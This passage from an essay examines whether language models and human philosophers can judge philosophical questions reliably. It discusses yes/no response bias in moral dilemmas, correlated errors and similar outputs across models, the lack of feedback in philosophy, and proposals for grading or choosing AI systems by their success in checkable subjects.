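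A model asked "Do you approve of breaking the rule? Answer only with yes or no" may answer "no" because it judges that breaking the rule is wrong, or because it tends to produce the word "no" or to choose whichever option comes last in the instruction. Asking "Do you oppose breaking the rule?" with the same instruction helps separate the judgment from these tendencies, because "no" now supports breaking the rule. If the model still answers "no", something besides its judgment is affecting the answer. The second question can't show whether the cause is the word or its position, because "no" comes last both times.

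Huang uses two quantities to separate the verdict from the rest. Let p₊ be the probability that the model supports breaking the rule when "yes" is the answer that supports it, and p₋ the probability when "no" is. Then

z = p₊ + p₋ − 1 (the model's stance)

b = p₊ − p₋ (its bias)

Both z and b range from −1 to 1. A positive z means the model favours breaking the rule, and a negative b means it is biased towards answering "no".

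In an invented example, a model answers "yes" to the "approve" question 30 per cent of the time and "no" to the "oppose" question 90 per cent of the time, so p₊ is 0.3, p₋ is 0.9, z is 0.2 and b is −0.6. The model leans slightly in favour of breaking the rule but is strongly biased toward answering "no". Someone who asked only the first question would conclude that it is against breaking the rule, while the second question alone would suggest that it is strongly in favour. An unbiased model with the same stance would support breaking the rule 60 per cent of the time on both questions.

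Huang also printed the options as "no or yes" to separate the effect of the word from the effect of its position. Suppose b is then −0.2 instead of −0.6. The average, −0.4, is the effect of the word. Half the difference, −0.2, is the effect of position, and the minus sign means a pull toward the last option. The two effects add up to −0.6 when "no" comes last and partly cancel, leaving −0.2, when it comes first.

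A model that says "yes" too often might be biased toward affirming whatever the question proposes rather than toward the word itself. Huang tested this by having models reply with A or B, where A stood for yes in some prompts and for no in others. Huang combined both letter assignments with both questions and both orders, giving eight forms of each dilemma. A model that still affirms too often across all eight tends to both approve of an act and oppose it.

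### Two very different biases

The table shows three of the models with reasoning switched off. The apparent bias is the bias a tester would measure by reversing the question while always printing "yes" first. It equals the sum of the word and position effects, apart from rounding.

| Model | Apparent bias | From the word | From position | Pull toward affirming, with letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
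| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.03 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −0.08 | −0.03 | about −0.05 | +0.42 |

Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" to nearly everything, whether the question was about approving or opposing, so its apparent bias was close to the maximum. When letters replaced the words "yes" and "no", it had no detectable tendency to reject things, so the bias was toward the word "no" and an answer's position on the page. These figures rest on incomplete data, because only 43 per cent of the planned sets of four matching yes-or-no answers were usable.

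GPT-5.6 Luna would pass the usual test, because reversing the question changed little. But with letters as labels, it had the strongest tendency to affirm of any configuration. The tendency appeared again when Huang replaced the letters with numbers, symbols and other labels, and its values ranged from 0.16 to 0.42.

Huang designed the test to remove the effects of wording, but the results still depended partly on how Huang reversed the question. In a further experiment, Huang rewrote the whole question around the opposite action instead of changing "approve" to "oppose". Luna's apparent bias then fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, too small to distinguish from zero, while Sonnet 4.5's grew slightly, from −0.91 to −0.96. So Sonnet 4.5 seems to have a general bias on yes-or-no questions, while Luna's may have more to do with the words "approve" and "oppose".

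All 23 configurations had at least one bias statistically distinguishable from zero, and 20 still did after a stricter analysis that corrected for multiple comparisons. Neither release date nor model size predicted how biased a model was. Claude Opus 5, one of the newest models tested, had word, position and letter biases with reasoning off. A developer therefore can't assume that the next model will have less response-form bias, or even the same kind.

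Reasoning before answering often reduced bias, but not always. It lowered Sonnet 4.5's apparent bias by 0.70, and at the highest reasoning setting Opus 5's biases were all small. In Claude Sonnet 4.6, it removed most of the effect of position but left the effect of the word. GPT-5.4 mini's apparent bias rose from 0.01 without reasoning to 0.19 with a little and 0.11 with more.

### Bias on close questions

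Response-form bias also depends on how close a dilemma is for the model. Huang describes this with the formula

p₊ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ + m)/s)) and p₋ = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − m)/s)),

where θ is the model's stance, measured without yes-or-no questions, m is its susceptibility to the form of the question, and s is how gradually its answers change as its stance changes.

Suppose a hypothetical model has m = −0.2 and s = 0.2. On a dilemma where it has no preference (θ = 0), p₊ is 0.27 and p₋ is 0.73, so b is −0.46. On a dilemma where it strongly favours breaking the rule (θ = 0.8), p₊ is 0.95 and p₋ is 0.99, so b is only −0.04. The model is equally susceptible in both cases, but a test of easy dilemmas like the second would make it look unbiased.

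Gemini 3 Flash had little apparent bias, but it was close to undecided on only three of the 18 dilemmas, so this is weak evidence that the form of a question doesn't affect its answers. The evidence is stronger for GPT-5.4 mini without reasoning, which had little bias even though it was close to undecided on 17 of them. Users are most likely to want a model's opinion on hard questions, where the form of the question may matter most.

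### The view beneath the answer

Huang measured θ by asking models to rate how acceptable each course was. The questions varied in their wording, their scale (such as 0 to 10 or 0 to 100) and which end of the scale meant "acceptable". Subtracting one course's rating from the other's gives a stance between −1 and 1. Stances typically differed by only 0.10 to 0.21 between versions of the questions.

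Most configurations also answered in their own words. Other models, from two companies, read each answer and recorded which course it chose. In the 22,471 answers where both found a clear decision, they never recorded opposite ones. The decisions correlated well with the graded ratings, with a median of 0.87 across configurations. The correlation was 0.84 for Sonnet 4.5 with reasoning off, which had answered "no" to nearly everything, so its judgments of the dilemmas were fairly stable even though its yes-or-no answers did not show this.

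An apparently human bias in a model may therefore be an artefact of the answer format. For example, some of the omission bias in the test about the injured deer may have been a tendency to say "no". A person who refuses to act in both versions presumably has some attitude to acting, such as a fear of blame. Even though their answers match, it would be a mistake to predict the model's behaviour from the person's, or to try to correct the model's bias by training it to be less cautious.

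The answer format can also hide a human bias. In the disease problem, the gamble is the second option in both wordings. A model that always chose the second option would choose the gamble whether the wording mentioned people saved or people dying. It would show no framing effect and would seem to have done much better than the philosophers. Presenting the options in both orders would reveal the problem.

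A stable view may still be a bad one. These dilemmas may have been in the models' training data, and Huang kept the stories fixed, so the results can't show whether an irrelevant change to a story would alter a model's judgment. Unpleasant but irrelevant stories did affect some small models. Huang's method removes one kind of error from the measurement, which makes any others easier to study.

### Instructions that backfire

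People often try to correct a bias they know about by telling themselves, or others, to think carefully and ignore whatever causes it. F. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBias*, tested such instructions on GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B. One instruction was to think carefully and base the decision only on objective facts. The results differed by the kind of bias.

| Kind of bias | Example | Effect of the instruction |
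|---|---|---|
| Response | Choosing the first answer to an opinion question because it is first | Score for ignoring position rose by 40.5 points |
| Social | Filling a gap in a story with a stereotype | Accuracy rose by 5.9 points |
| Information processing | Preferring whichever of two products comes first | Accuracy fell by 1.1 points |
| Judgment | Moving an estimate toward an irrelevant number | Accuracy fell by 4.4 points |

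The gain in the first row is hard to interpret exactly because the score is highest when a model chooses the first option half the time. Many questions had more than two options, so random choice would pick the first only 36.8 per cent of the time and score about 74 out of 100. Still, the models had been choosing the first option 77 to 79 per cent of the time, which left plenty of room to improve.

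In the last row, a model counts as accurate when the misleading detail does not change its answer. With the instruction, the detail changed answers more often. The effect is small and all three models are now old, but it is a reason not to assume that a sensible instruction is harmless. Asking models to imagine the reverse of a dilemma backfired in a similar way.

*CogBias* suggests that response and social biases are shallow habits that models acquire in later training, whereas the other two kinds are more deeply embedded, but its evidence for this is mixed. The researchers found patterns of internal activity associated with each kind of bias and subtracted them while the models worked, which reduced bias by 26 to 32 per cent. But subtracting random patterns also reduced bias, and the patterns associated with bias did only 1.6 per cent better. A pattern for one kind of bias also worked about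 as well on the others. The procedure may therefore reduce biased answers just by disturbing the model. In Qwen, removing judgment bias this way also lowered scores on tests of general ability by 19 percentage points.

Remedies for human error usually assume a particular cause. Telling someone to slow down should help if she was judging hastily, but a model that favours the last option may still do so when told to slow down. A better remedy for the model is to ask the question in both orders and average the answers.

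### When advisers make the same mistakes

A philosopher's mistake about free will mainly affects her, and a colleague with a different background may notice it. A popular model can repeat the same mistake in thousands of conversations at once. Checking its answer against other models helps only to the extent that their errors are independent.

Suppose five advisers are each right 70 per cent of the time, and a user adopts the majority's answer to a yes-or-no question. If their errors are independent, the majority is right

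10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 84 per cent

of the time. If all five always give the same answer, it is right only 70 per cent of the time. If they do so on half the questions and judge independently on the rest, it is right about 77 per cent of the time. The user would also see unanimous agreement very often, and might take it as a sign that the answer is right.

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often models give the same wrong answer to multiple-choice questions, using two public collections of results that covered 71 and 349 models. When two models in the first collection were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. In the second collection, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Models from the same company made more similar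 errors, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

This last result is discouraging because a user with an important question will probably consult the best models available. It also affects models that grade other models. Kim and colleagues found that these graders overestimate the accuracy of weaker models, since a grader marks a wrong answer as right whenever it would have made the same mistake.

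Random choice is too easy a baseline for judging how often models agree on wrong answers. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, and people taking the same exam might also converge on them. Two accurate models may also agree on a "wrong" answer because the answer key is mistaken. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a fairer baseline. For each pair of models, it uses the other models' errors to estimate how likely two wrong answers to a given question are to match.

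It also counts shared errors differently. Suppose, as an invented example, that two models each get 30 of 100 questions wrong. Both get 20 of the same questions wrong, and they give the same wrong answer to 12 of those. By Kim and colleagues' measure, they agree on 12 of 20, or 60 per cent. The newer measure divides by all the questions that at least one of them got wrong, which gives 12 of 40, or 30 per cent. The first figure measures how often the models make the same mistake when both are wrong. The second also reflects how often one model could have caught the other's mistake.

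Shared errors can also be confident. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four models got six wrong, and when GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, each tended to give it consistently. There were too few shared errors to establish how much of this was chance. But on those questions, consistency within each model and agreement between companies' models would both have misled a user who treated them as separate signs of truth.

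### Similar ideas and similar morals

Philosophers also need new ideas and objections, which exam questions don't measure. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) gave 25 models 100 open-ended requests, such as writing a motto or describing a product. They converted each response into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compared the lists. The average similarity between different models' responses ranged from 71 to 82 per cent. Responses from the same model were even closer, averaging above 80 per cent similarity for 79 per cent of the requests. DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o, which were made by different companies, both used the phrase "Elevate your iPhone with our" in a product description.

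Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) argued in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* that these figures exaggerate the problem, because any two answers to the same request will have a good deal in common. When they compared answers that expressed different ideas, 20 to 32 per cent of the pairs still had a similarity above 80 per cent. The original pairs exceeded that level two or three times as often, so some of the effect remains. They also pointed out that Jiang and colleagues had no human responses for comparison. Wenger and Kenett made that comparison in a separate study and found that language models' responses to creative tasks were much more alike than people's.

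The best-known example of this similarity is a request for a metaphor about time. Schaeffer and colleagues gave the same request to 15 newer models from three companies, and 80.5 per cent of the 750 responses mentioned a river. Time was one of the least varied of the 12 subjects tested, and the models also offered other comparisons, including a pickpocket and a glacier. The responses reliably became more varied when the researchers changed the prompt. A philosopher could probably get more varied objections from a model in the same way, though varied wording wouldn't guarantee that the objections were independent of the model's blind spots.

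There is some evidence that models also resemble one another in moral judgment. Huang found that the models mostly ranked the dilemmas in a similar order. On one dilemma about Rwanda, the graded ratings of 22 of the 23 configurations favoured keeping the rule, whereas in earlier research about 40 per cent of people given the same story chose to break it. Someone who consulted only these models about that dilemma would see little sign that people disagree. The models divided more evenly on several other dilemmas, so Rwanda is an extreme case.

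The exception was Gemini 3 Flash, which strongly favoured breaking the rule on this dilemma and differed from the other models on several more. Its written reasons gave more weight to the consequences, and it chose the same course when it answered in its own words, so it had not misunderstood the rating scale. The results do not show whether it was right. A user who discarded it for disagreeing with the majority would lose the only model whose disagreement might lead it to look for flaws in the others' answers.

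Human philosophers aren't independent of one another either. They read the same books, and the wording of the disease problem shifted their choices in the same direction. But they disagree about questions such as Newcomb's problem, and people on each side have good reason to look for mistakes in the other side's arguments. Mercier and Sperber's hope that biased arguers will correct each other depends on this kind of disagreement. A user can assign opposite sides to two copies of a model, but both copies may overlook the same objection.

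## The lack of feedback in philosophy

In most subjects, something eventually exposes a mistake, even one that everybody makes. A bridge collapses, a patient dies or a program crashes. A mistaken theory of free will causes no comparable failure. AI systems lack this feedback as much as philosophers do, so the lack of feedback is the best candidate for a shared cause of failure.

### When experts can trust their intuitions

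Daniel Kahneman made his name by documenting errors in intuitive judgment, and the psychologist Gary Klein by studying people whose intuitions are very good. They expected to disagree about expertise but found that they mostly agreed. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, named two conditions for skilled intuition:

- The environment must be regular enough to offer valid cues about what is happening or will happen.
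- The person must have enough opportunity to learn those cues, which takes practice and good feedback.

Nurses who care for newborns meet both conditions. Some could detect life-threatening infections before blood tests did, though at first they couldn't explain how. Researchers questioned them about particular cases and found that the nurses were using real signs, some of which had not yet appeared in the medical literature. But Philip Tetlock found that political experts' long-term forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Kahneman and Klein think that large historical events are too irregular for anyone to learn to predict them.

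People can also learn the wrong lesson from experience. An early twentieth-century physician often sensed which patients on his ward were about to develop typhoid. To confirm it, he examined their tongues without washing his hands between patients. This infected them, and each new case made his intuition seem more reliable.

Confidence doesn't show whether someone meets the two conditions. As a young army psychologist, Kahneman felt certain that he could tell which candidates would make good officers. Statistics from the training school showed that his assessments were almost worthless, but he still felt certain. A philosopher can feel just as certain about a thought experiment, but she will receive no comparable data on whether her judgments are correct.

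In 1992, James Shanteau reviewed research on many professions and listed those in which experts had performed well and those in which they had performed badly. The first list included livestock judges, astronomers, physicists and mathematicians, and the second included stockbrokers, clinical psychologists and court judges. Philosophers weren't on either list. Nurses, physicians and auditors were on both because they were good at some parts of their jobs and not others. Kahneman and Klein think such uneven expertise is normal.

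### Applying the conditions to philosophers

In *Are philosophers expert intuiters?*, Weinberg, Gonnerman and colleagues (2010) used research on expertise to argue against the expertise defence, which holds that philosophers' training protects them from ordinary people's mistakes. They considered three things that training might provide: better concepts, mastery of established theories, and practical skill with hypothetical cases. They found no good reason to believe that any of these protects philosophers. Unlike chess players and livestock judges, philosophers don't see a huge number of cases and soon learn the right verdict on each.

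Steve Clarke argued in 2013 that philosophers are very unlikely to have developed accurate intuitions, because they lack feedback on their judgments. A nurse who suspects that a patient is about to have a heart attack soon finds out whether she was right, but nobody can directly discover what morality requires.

*The influence of philosophical training on the evaluation of philosophical cases* (Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel, 2023) followed undergraduates in philosophy and other subjects. According to Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?*, the study lasted three and a half years and attributed the philosophy students' different intuitions to their having learned the standard verdicts on particular cases. If that is right, a teacher may pass on a verdict that her students later find intuitive, and their agreement then looks like independent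 support. A language model trained on the same textbooks can add to this false support.

The philosopher Theodore Bach thinks Clarke's inference fails. In *Why the Empirical Study of Non-Philosophical Expertise Does Not Undermine the Status...*, he points out that the research mostly concerns people who predict events, intervene in them, or sort things into existing categories. Feedback from the environment suits those tasks. A philosopher who analyses knowledge isn't predicting anything, and her theory might succeed by being simple, coherent and able to unify other ideas. She can get feedback on these qualities without observing anything. Paul Thagard's computer program ECHO, for example, calculates how well a set of explanations fits together.

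Bach also objects that many of the supposedly bad experts did worse than a statistical formula, not worse than novices. In Pennsylvania, a formula that used only an offender's previous convictions, type of offence and violations of prison rules predicted reoffending better than the parole board's four-step procedure. But somebody first had to work out which facts to use, and Bach thinks philosophical work is more like working that out than like applying the formula.

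These objections show that Clarke's "very unlikely" is too strong. But simplicity and coherence don't fully replace the missing feedback, because a theory can have both and still be false. An astrologer, for example, could make her system simpler and more coherent without making it true. Bach's alternative works best if success in philosophy consists only of these qualities, or if they are reliable signs of truth, and philosophers disagree about both.

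Philosophers probably have uneven expertise too. A colleague can correct a philosopher's invalid inference by showing her a counterexample that she has to accept, but nobody corrects her when she starts from a false premise that most of her colleagues think is obviously true. This would explain why philosophers do well on tests of reasoning while their judgments about moral cases shift as much as other people's.

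### Training without an answer key

The same difference exists in the training of language models. Suppose a model attempts a hard mathematical question 100 times and is right 10 times. A program can pick out the 10 right answers, and training then makes answers like them more likely. If the question is philosophical, someone has to judge the answers.

If a model gets 10 of 100 answers right, and raters accept 60 per cent of the right answers and 40 per cent of the wrong ones, they accept 6 right answers and 36 wrong ones. About 14 per cent of the answers they reinforce are then right, which is only slightly better than 10 per cent, but the gain compounds. If each round of training brings the model's share of right answers up to that of the accepted ones, it multiplies the odds of a right answer by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. After ten rounds, the model is right about 86 per cent of the time.

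If the raters instead accept 40 per cent of the right answers and 60 per cent of the wrong ones, the model is right about 0.2 per cent of the time after ten rounds. Poor feedback can therefore still train a model well if raters accept right answers more often than wrong ones, but if they consistently make a mistake, the model learns to make it too. In philosophy, no one can tell from the ratings whether raters favour right answers or wrong ones, and they may be rewarding whatever pleases them.

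The lack of an answer key also makes progress in philosophy hard to measure. In mathematics, developers can give successive models the same difficult problems and count how many each gets right. If the newest model solves far more than its predecessors, it has become better at that kind of mathematics.

People can find and fix mistakes in a mathematical answer key, but an error in a philosophical answer key would look just like an ordinary disagreement. Philosophy has no score comparable to those in mathematics, so nobody can tell whether AI systems now get 5 per cent or 95 per cent of its contested questions right.

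### Tests of philosophical reasoning

One way researchers have still been able to test parts of philosophical reasoning is to ask whether a model can write like a philosopher. *From Text to Discovery* (2026), a survey of language models in research, describes findings that GPT-3 could produce text comparable to that of professional philosophers such as Daniel Dennett, and that it was especially convincing to non-specialists. GPT-3 dates from 2020, long before models were good at mathematics. Such a test can show that a model imitates Dennett well without showing whether what it wrote is right.

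Another approach is to test only questions that logic can settle. *Normative Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025) gave five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B, problems about obligation and about knowledge, and compared their responses with expected answers. Such a test can show that a model has drawn the wrong conclusion from an obligation, but not whether anyone really has that obligation.

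A program could also check impossibility proofs line by line, such as Amartya Sen's 1970 proof that no society can always respect both unanimous preferences and a minimal form of individual liberty. But checking a proof like this doesn't show which principle to give up or whether the proof is interesting.

*A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) comes closer to the hard part of philosophy because it tests how well models judge arguments, using existing ratings instead of an answer key. There was reason to doubt that more capable models would do better on this test. Models learn from both good and bad conceptual reasoning, and the training that turns them into assistants might bring out the bad reasoning. Safety training might also discourage them from questioning widely accepted ideas, which philosophers often need to do.

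The ranking mostly matched the models' general reputations. GPT-5 did better than GPT-4.1, and Claude Opus 4 better than its predecessor, Claude 3 Opus. Within a generation, the larger Claude Opus did better than Claude Sonnet, and Gemini Pro better than Gemini Flash. Worked examples in the prompt could make models reason much more thoroughly, which prevented some but not all of their failures.

This is the best available evidence that philosophical judgment improves along with other abilities. However, a ranking shows only which models are better than others, and all of them could be poor. The score measures agreement with the raters, so a model that shared their mistakes would score higher. Judging an argument is also a different task from producing one.

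In the essay *Towards the Operationalization of Philosophy & Wisdom*, Thane Ruthenis says that philosophy lacks definitions precise enough to show whether an attempt at it has succeeded, and he proposes some. Philosophers would have to accept his definitions before using them as a test, and any dispute over them would itself be philosophical.

### Does skill in checkable subjects spread?

The lack of direct feedback in philosophy would matter much less if training on mathematics and code also improved a model's philosophy. Early evidence was discouraging. OpenAI's o1, released in 2024, was one of the first models trained to reason at length. In OpenAI's comparisons, it did far better than GPT-4o on subjects with clear answers, such as calculus and chemistry, but improved much less where answers were harder to grade, and did slightly worse in personal writing.

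The newer ranking of models as judges of arguments is more encouraging, but it can't show what caused the improvement, because GPT-5 differs from GPT-4.1 in many ways besides its training on checkable answers. Other results are mixed. Models trained to reason at length hold their positions better under pressure, but models specialised for reasoning showed the opposite of the usual bias towards a named victim.

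In a cleaner experiment, researchers would train some copies of one base model on mathematics and code, train others on something else for equally long, and compare how well they judge philosophical arguments. A difference would be due to the training. Researchers could repeat this with forecasting or law in place of mathematics to find out which checkable subjects most improve this judgment.

Pretraining data may limit how much training on mathematics improves a model's reasoning about philosophy. The data contains a lot of bad reasoning about philosophical questions, but little in published mathematics. Training on mathematics may therefore bring out good habits the model already learned from mathematical text without replacing the bad habits it learned from arguments about questions like free will.

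Lack of feedback contributes to failures in philosophy by both humans and AI systems, but it needn't affect them equally. A philosopher studies mathematics for a few years at most, whereas a model can get feedback on millions of problems with checkable answers. If the skills it learns from them transfer to philosophy, the model might overcome a disadvantage that no philosopher can. We can learn little from human experience about whether this will happen, because no human has had so much feedback on related subjects.

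### Whether philosophy is a special case

The philosopher Timothy Williamson argues that philosophy is a science, though not a natural science. Mathematics isn't a natural science either, and he thinks philosophy differs from other sciences no more than they differ from one another. If he is right, an AI system that becomes good at theoretical inquiry in general should become good at philosophy too.

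Dai thinks philosophy lacks formal foundations like those of mathematics and natural science. Mathematicians can derive nearly all of mathematics from axiomatic set theory, a short list of assumptions. Natural science has Solomonoff induction, an idealised rule for predicting data that gives simpler explanations more weight. Neither is perfect, but Dai challenges anyone who calls philosophy a science to produce an equivalent for it.

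A subject can do well without a formal account of its methods, as science did for centuries before Ray Solomonoff described his rule for induction in the 1960s. But those scientists could check their conclusions by experiment. An AI system that concluded that 2 + 2 = 5 or that quantum mechanics is false would soon run into trouble with its calculations or its machines. If it reached a false moral conclusion, it could act on that conclusion forever without anything going wrong that it would recognise as a failure. This difference remains even if we call philosophy a science.

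Carlsmith takes a position between the two. He thinks it plausible that much of philosophy extends clear thinking in general, aided by logic, consistency with the evidence, and habits that have worked elsewhere, such as preferring simple theories. All of these could carry over from subjects where answers can be checked. But he also thinks philosophy may be harder to evaluate than other subjects that lack quick tests. People can judge a forecaster by how her earlier predictions turned out, but ethics never produces such results. They can see a consensus form without being able to observe whether it is right.

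A pessimist can also point to philosophers' lasting disagreements. *Philosophy Needs to Trust Your Rationality Even Though It Shouldn't* presents the argument that a method is unreliable if it leads equally careful experts to incompatible conclusions. In the older survey it cites, 25 per cent of philosophers favoured ethical theories based on duty, 24 per cent favoured those based on consequences, and 18 per cent favoured those based on virtue.

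Physics and logic were once parts of philosophy, and each became a separate subject after people found good methods for it. Because philosophy is left with the remaining questions, philosophers' methods may be better than their record suggests. This isn't very reassuring about AI systems, though, because nobody has found a way to check answers to those questions.

### What evolution managed without philosophical feedback

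Bentham's Bulldog replies that people have gained philosophical knowledge even though evolution never selected for it. He adds that people know many other things nobody can check, for example that stars beyond the edge of the visible universe still exist, and that the universe is billions of years old, not five minutes old with a false appearance of age.

Perhaps people know the answers to some philosophical questions only because those answers depend on their own attitudes. Bentham's Bulldog replies that God's existence and the nature of time can't depend on people's attitudes. If moral truth did depend on what people would value in ideal conditions, he thinks AI would find it more easily, since what people would value can in principle be checked.

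The evolution analogy is useful because evolution provided a kind of feedback on reasoning. People whose reasoning helped them find food, make tools or predict their neighbours' behaviour tended to have more children. The resulting abilities later proved useful for philosophy, so skill has spread from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones at least once.

It is harder to say how far this ability spread. Nearly everyone accepts the example of the distant stars, so a model could learn it by reading, without much philosophical skill. Contested cases would be better evidence of philosophical ability, but they don't clearly show knowledge. For example, Bentham's Bulldog claims to know the answer to Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle about how confident someone should be that a coin landed heads when the coin decides whether she is woken once or twice. Other philosophers are confident of a different answer.

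The tasks also differed, since evolution selected for a wide range of abilities, including understanding one another, and some of these may matter more for ethics than mathematics does. Bentham's Bulldog expects developers to do better than evolution because they will aim more directly at philosophical competence. But developers can aim directly at philosophical competence only if they can tell when they are getting closer to it, and it is doubtful that they can.

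### Graders and successive models

To solve this problem, he proposes that philosophers grade AI systems and that each system then help to grade the next. This works only if the grader at every step can recognise philosophy that is better than its own.

In some subjects, people can recognize good answers that they couldn't find themselves. Kahneman and Klein give the example of a word puzzle that asks for one word associated with "dive", "light" and "rocket". Few people quickly find the answer, "sky", but everyone sees that it is right. Chess grandmasters couldn't find some of Bobby Fischer's ideas themselves, but they could see that they were good when someone led them through the moves.

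However, both examples come from regular environments. "Sky" is the right answer to the puzzle simply because people share the relevant associations. A philosophical argument might also feel right because it fits its readers' shared associations, but a moral claim isn't true merely because readers share that feeling. A chess player who is shown a bad idea can look for the reply that refutes it. Readers of philosophy can look for objections too, but they have no agreed way to tell when an objection has succeeded.

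Recognising the best answer may sometimes be as hard as finding it. To be sure that a chess move is the best one, a player has to consider every reply, every answer to each reply, and so on, which is the same work as finding the move. An argument may be like this if its quality depends on the best objections to it, the best responses to those objections, and so on. Graders can still improve a model without being certain, as the earlier calculation showed, if they are right somewhat more often than not. But if the first graders share a mistaken assumption, they may train it into the first system, which may then reward it when grading the next one.

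Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges two other ways the plan might fail. Graders might lose the ability to recognise better philosophy above a certain level, though he would find it surprising if this happened abruptly. Or perhaps the ideal follower of Kant reasons as well as the ideal utilitarian, so grading for skill would never decide between them. He replies that people know many things that could be denied without contradiction, so philosophical competence must involve more than formal skill. That seems right, but his graders would then have to reward the rest of that competence too, which is harder to grade than logic.

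### Choosing methods by their success elsewhere

Carl Shulman, a researcher who writes about the future of AI, has a proposal that avoids relying on philosophers' judgment. As Bentham's Bulldog describes it, developers would proceed like this:

1. They train several superintelligent systems to reason in different ways. One might give intuitions more weight, for example, and another might care more about simplicity.
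2. They test the systems on questions with checkable answers in subjects such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting.
3. They ask the most successful systems the philosophical questions and trust their answers.

How well this works depends on the correlation between success on checkable questions and success in philosophy, which nobody knows. If developers compare 100 systems whose scores on checkable questions follow a normal distribution, the best will probably score about 2.5 standard deviations above average. If the correlation is 0.8, that system should be about 2 standard deviations above average in philosophy. With a correlation of 0.3, its expected advantage is only 0.75 standard deviations, and with no correlation it is zero.

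People tend to overestimate how well exceptional performance at one task predicts performance at another. When Kahneman and Klein describe a student who could read fluently at age four, most readers immediately expect her university grades to be equally exceptional, although early reading predicts grades only weakly. People might make the same mistake with an AI system whose forecasts were astonishingly good, by expecting it to be equally good at philosophy.

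The tests also can't detect differences that don't affect the scores. Two systems could be equally good at mathematics, physics and forecasting even if only one of them thinks that saving enough lives can justify breaking a promise. Their scores wouldn't show which one is right about that. Bentham's Bulldog accepts a version of this problem, since good methods may not be enough without the right starting intuitions. He hopes that the training that makes a system superintelligent will also give it generally accurate intuitions.

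Developers could partly test the idea behind the proposal by choosing the best methods using mathematics and physics alone, then checking whether those methods also do best at forecasting, where answers take longer to arrive. If success didn't carry over even between checkable subjects, there would be little reason to expect it to carry over to ethics. If it did, the result would support the proposal only modestly, because forecasting has right answers and ethics may not.

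### Agreement between AI systems

Bentham's Bulldog also suggests training several AI systems and trusting them where they converge, reasoning that systems that are finding the truth should end up agreeing. That is reasonable, but systems can agree for other reasons. Today's leading models learn from much the same text and often make the same mistakes, so their agreement is weak evidence. Systems built for Shulman's proposal would reason in different ways, but they might keep the same blind spots if developers started from the same base model each time.

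Some kinds of agreement between AI systems would be stronger evidence than others. If systems that began with opposite views reached the same conclusion after examining each other's arguments, their starting points couldn't explain the agreement, though a shared weakness for a certain kind of argument still might. Agreement on a conclusion that most of the training text rejects would also be harder to explain as imitation. However, people would be more inclined to dismiss such a conclusion as a mistake, so the most informative agreement might persuade the fewest people.

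### Questions whose answers may depend on people

All these proposals assume there is a right answer to find. Carlsmith doubts that there always is. His example is whether it is morally acceptable to use pigs in medical experiments. Existing moral practice doesn't clearly settle the question, and people could extend that practice in more than one way. There may be no fact that makes one extension correct, but people may still care which one an AI system chooses, because one way of extending their values is in some sense theirs.

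If so, teaching ethics to an AI system would be more like bringing it up in a culture than like teaching it physics. Shulman's proposal wouldn't be enough by itself, because a system with the best methods for every subject where answers can be checked could still extend moral ideas in a way that people would reject after careful thought. Agreement among AI systems wouldn't settle the matter either, since they could all agree on an extension other than the one people would choose.

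In principle, people could provide a kind of feedback by thinking carefully about a question and reporting what they concluded. This feedback would be slow, and Carlsmith notes that people might disagree even after long reflection, so developers would have to decide whose reflection counts. An AI system could also influence the result. Carlsmith describes a case in which a system can predict that people will answer differently depending on how it presents a question, so it can't ask them without affecting their answer.
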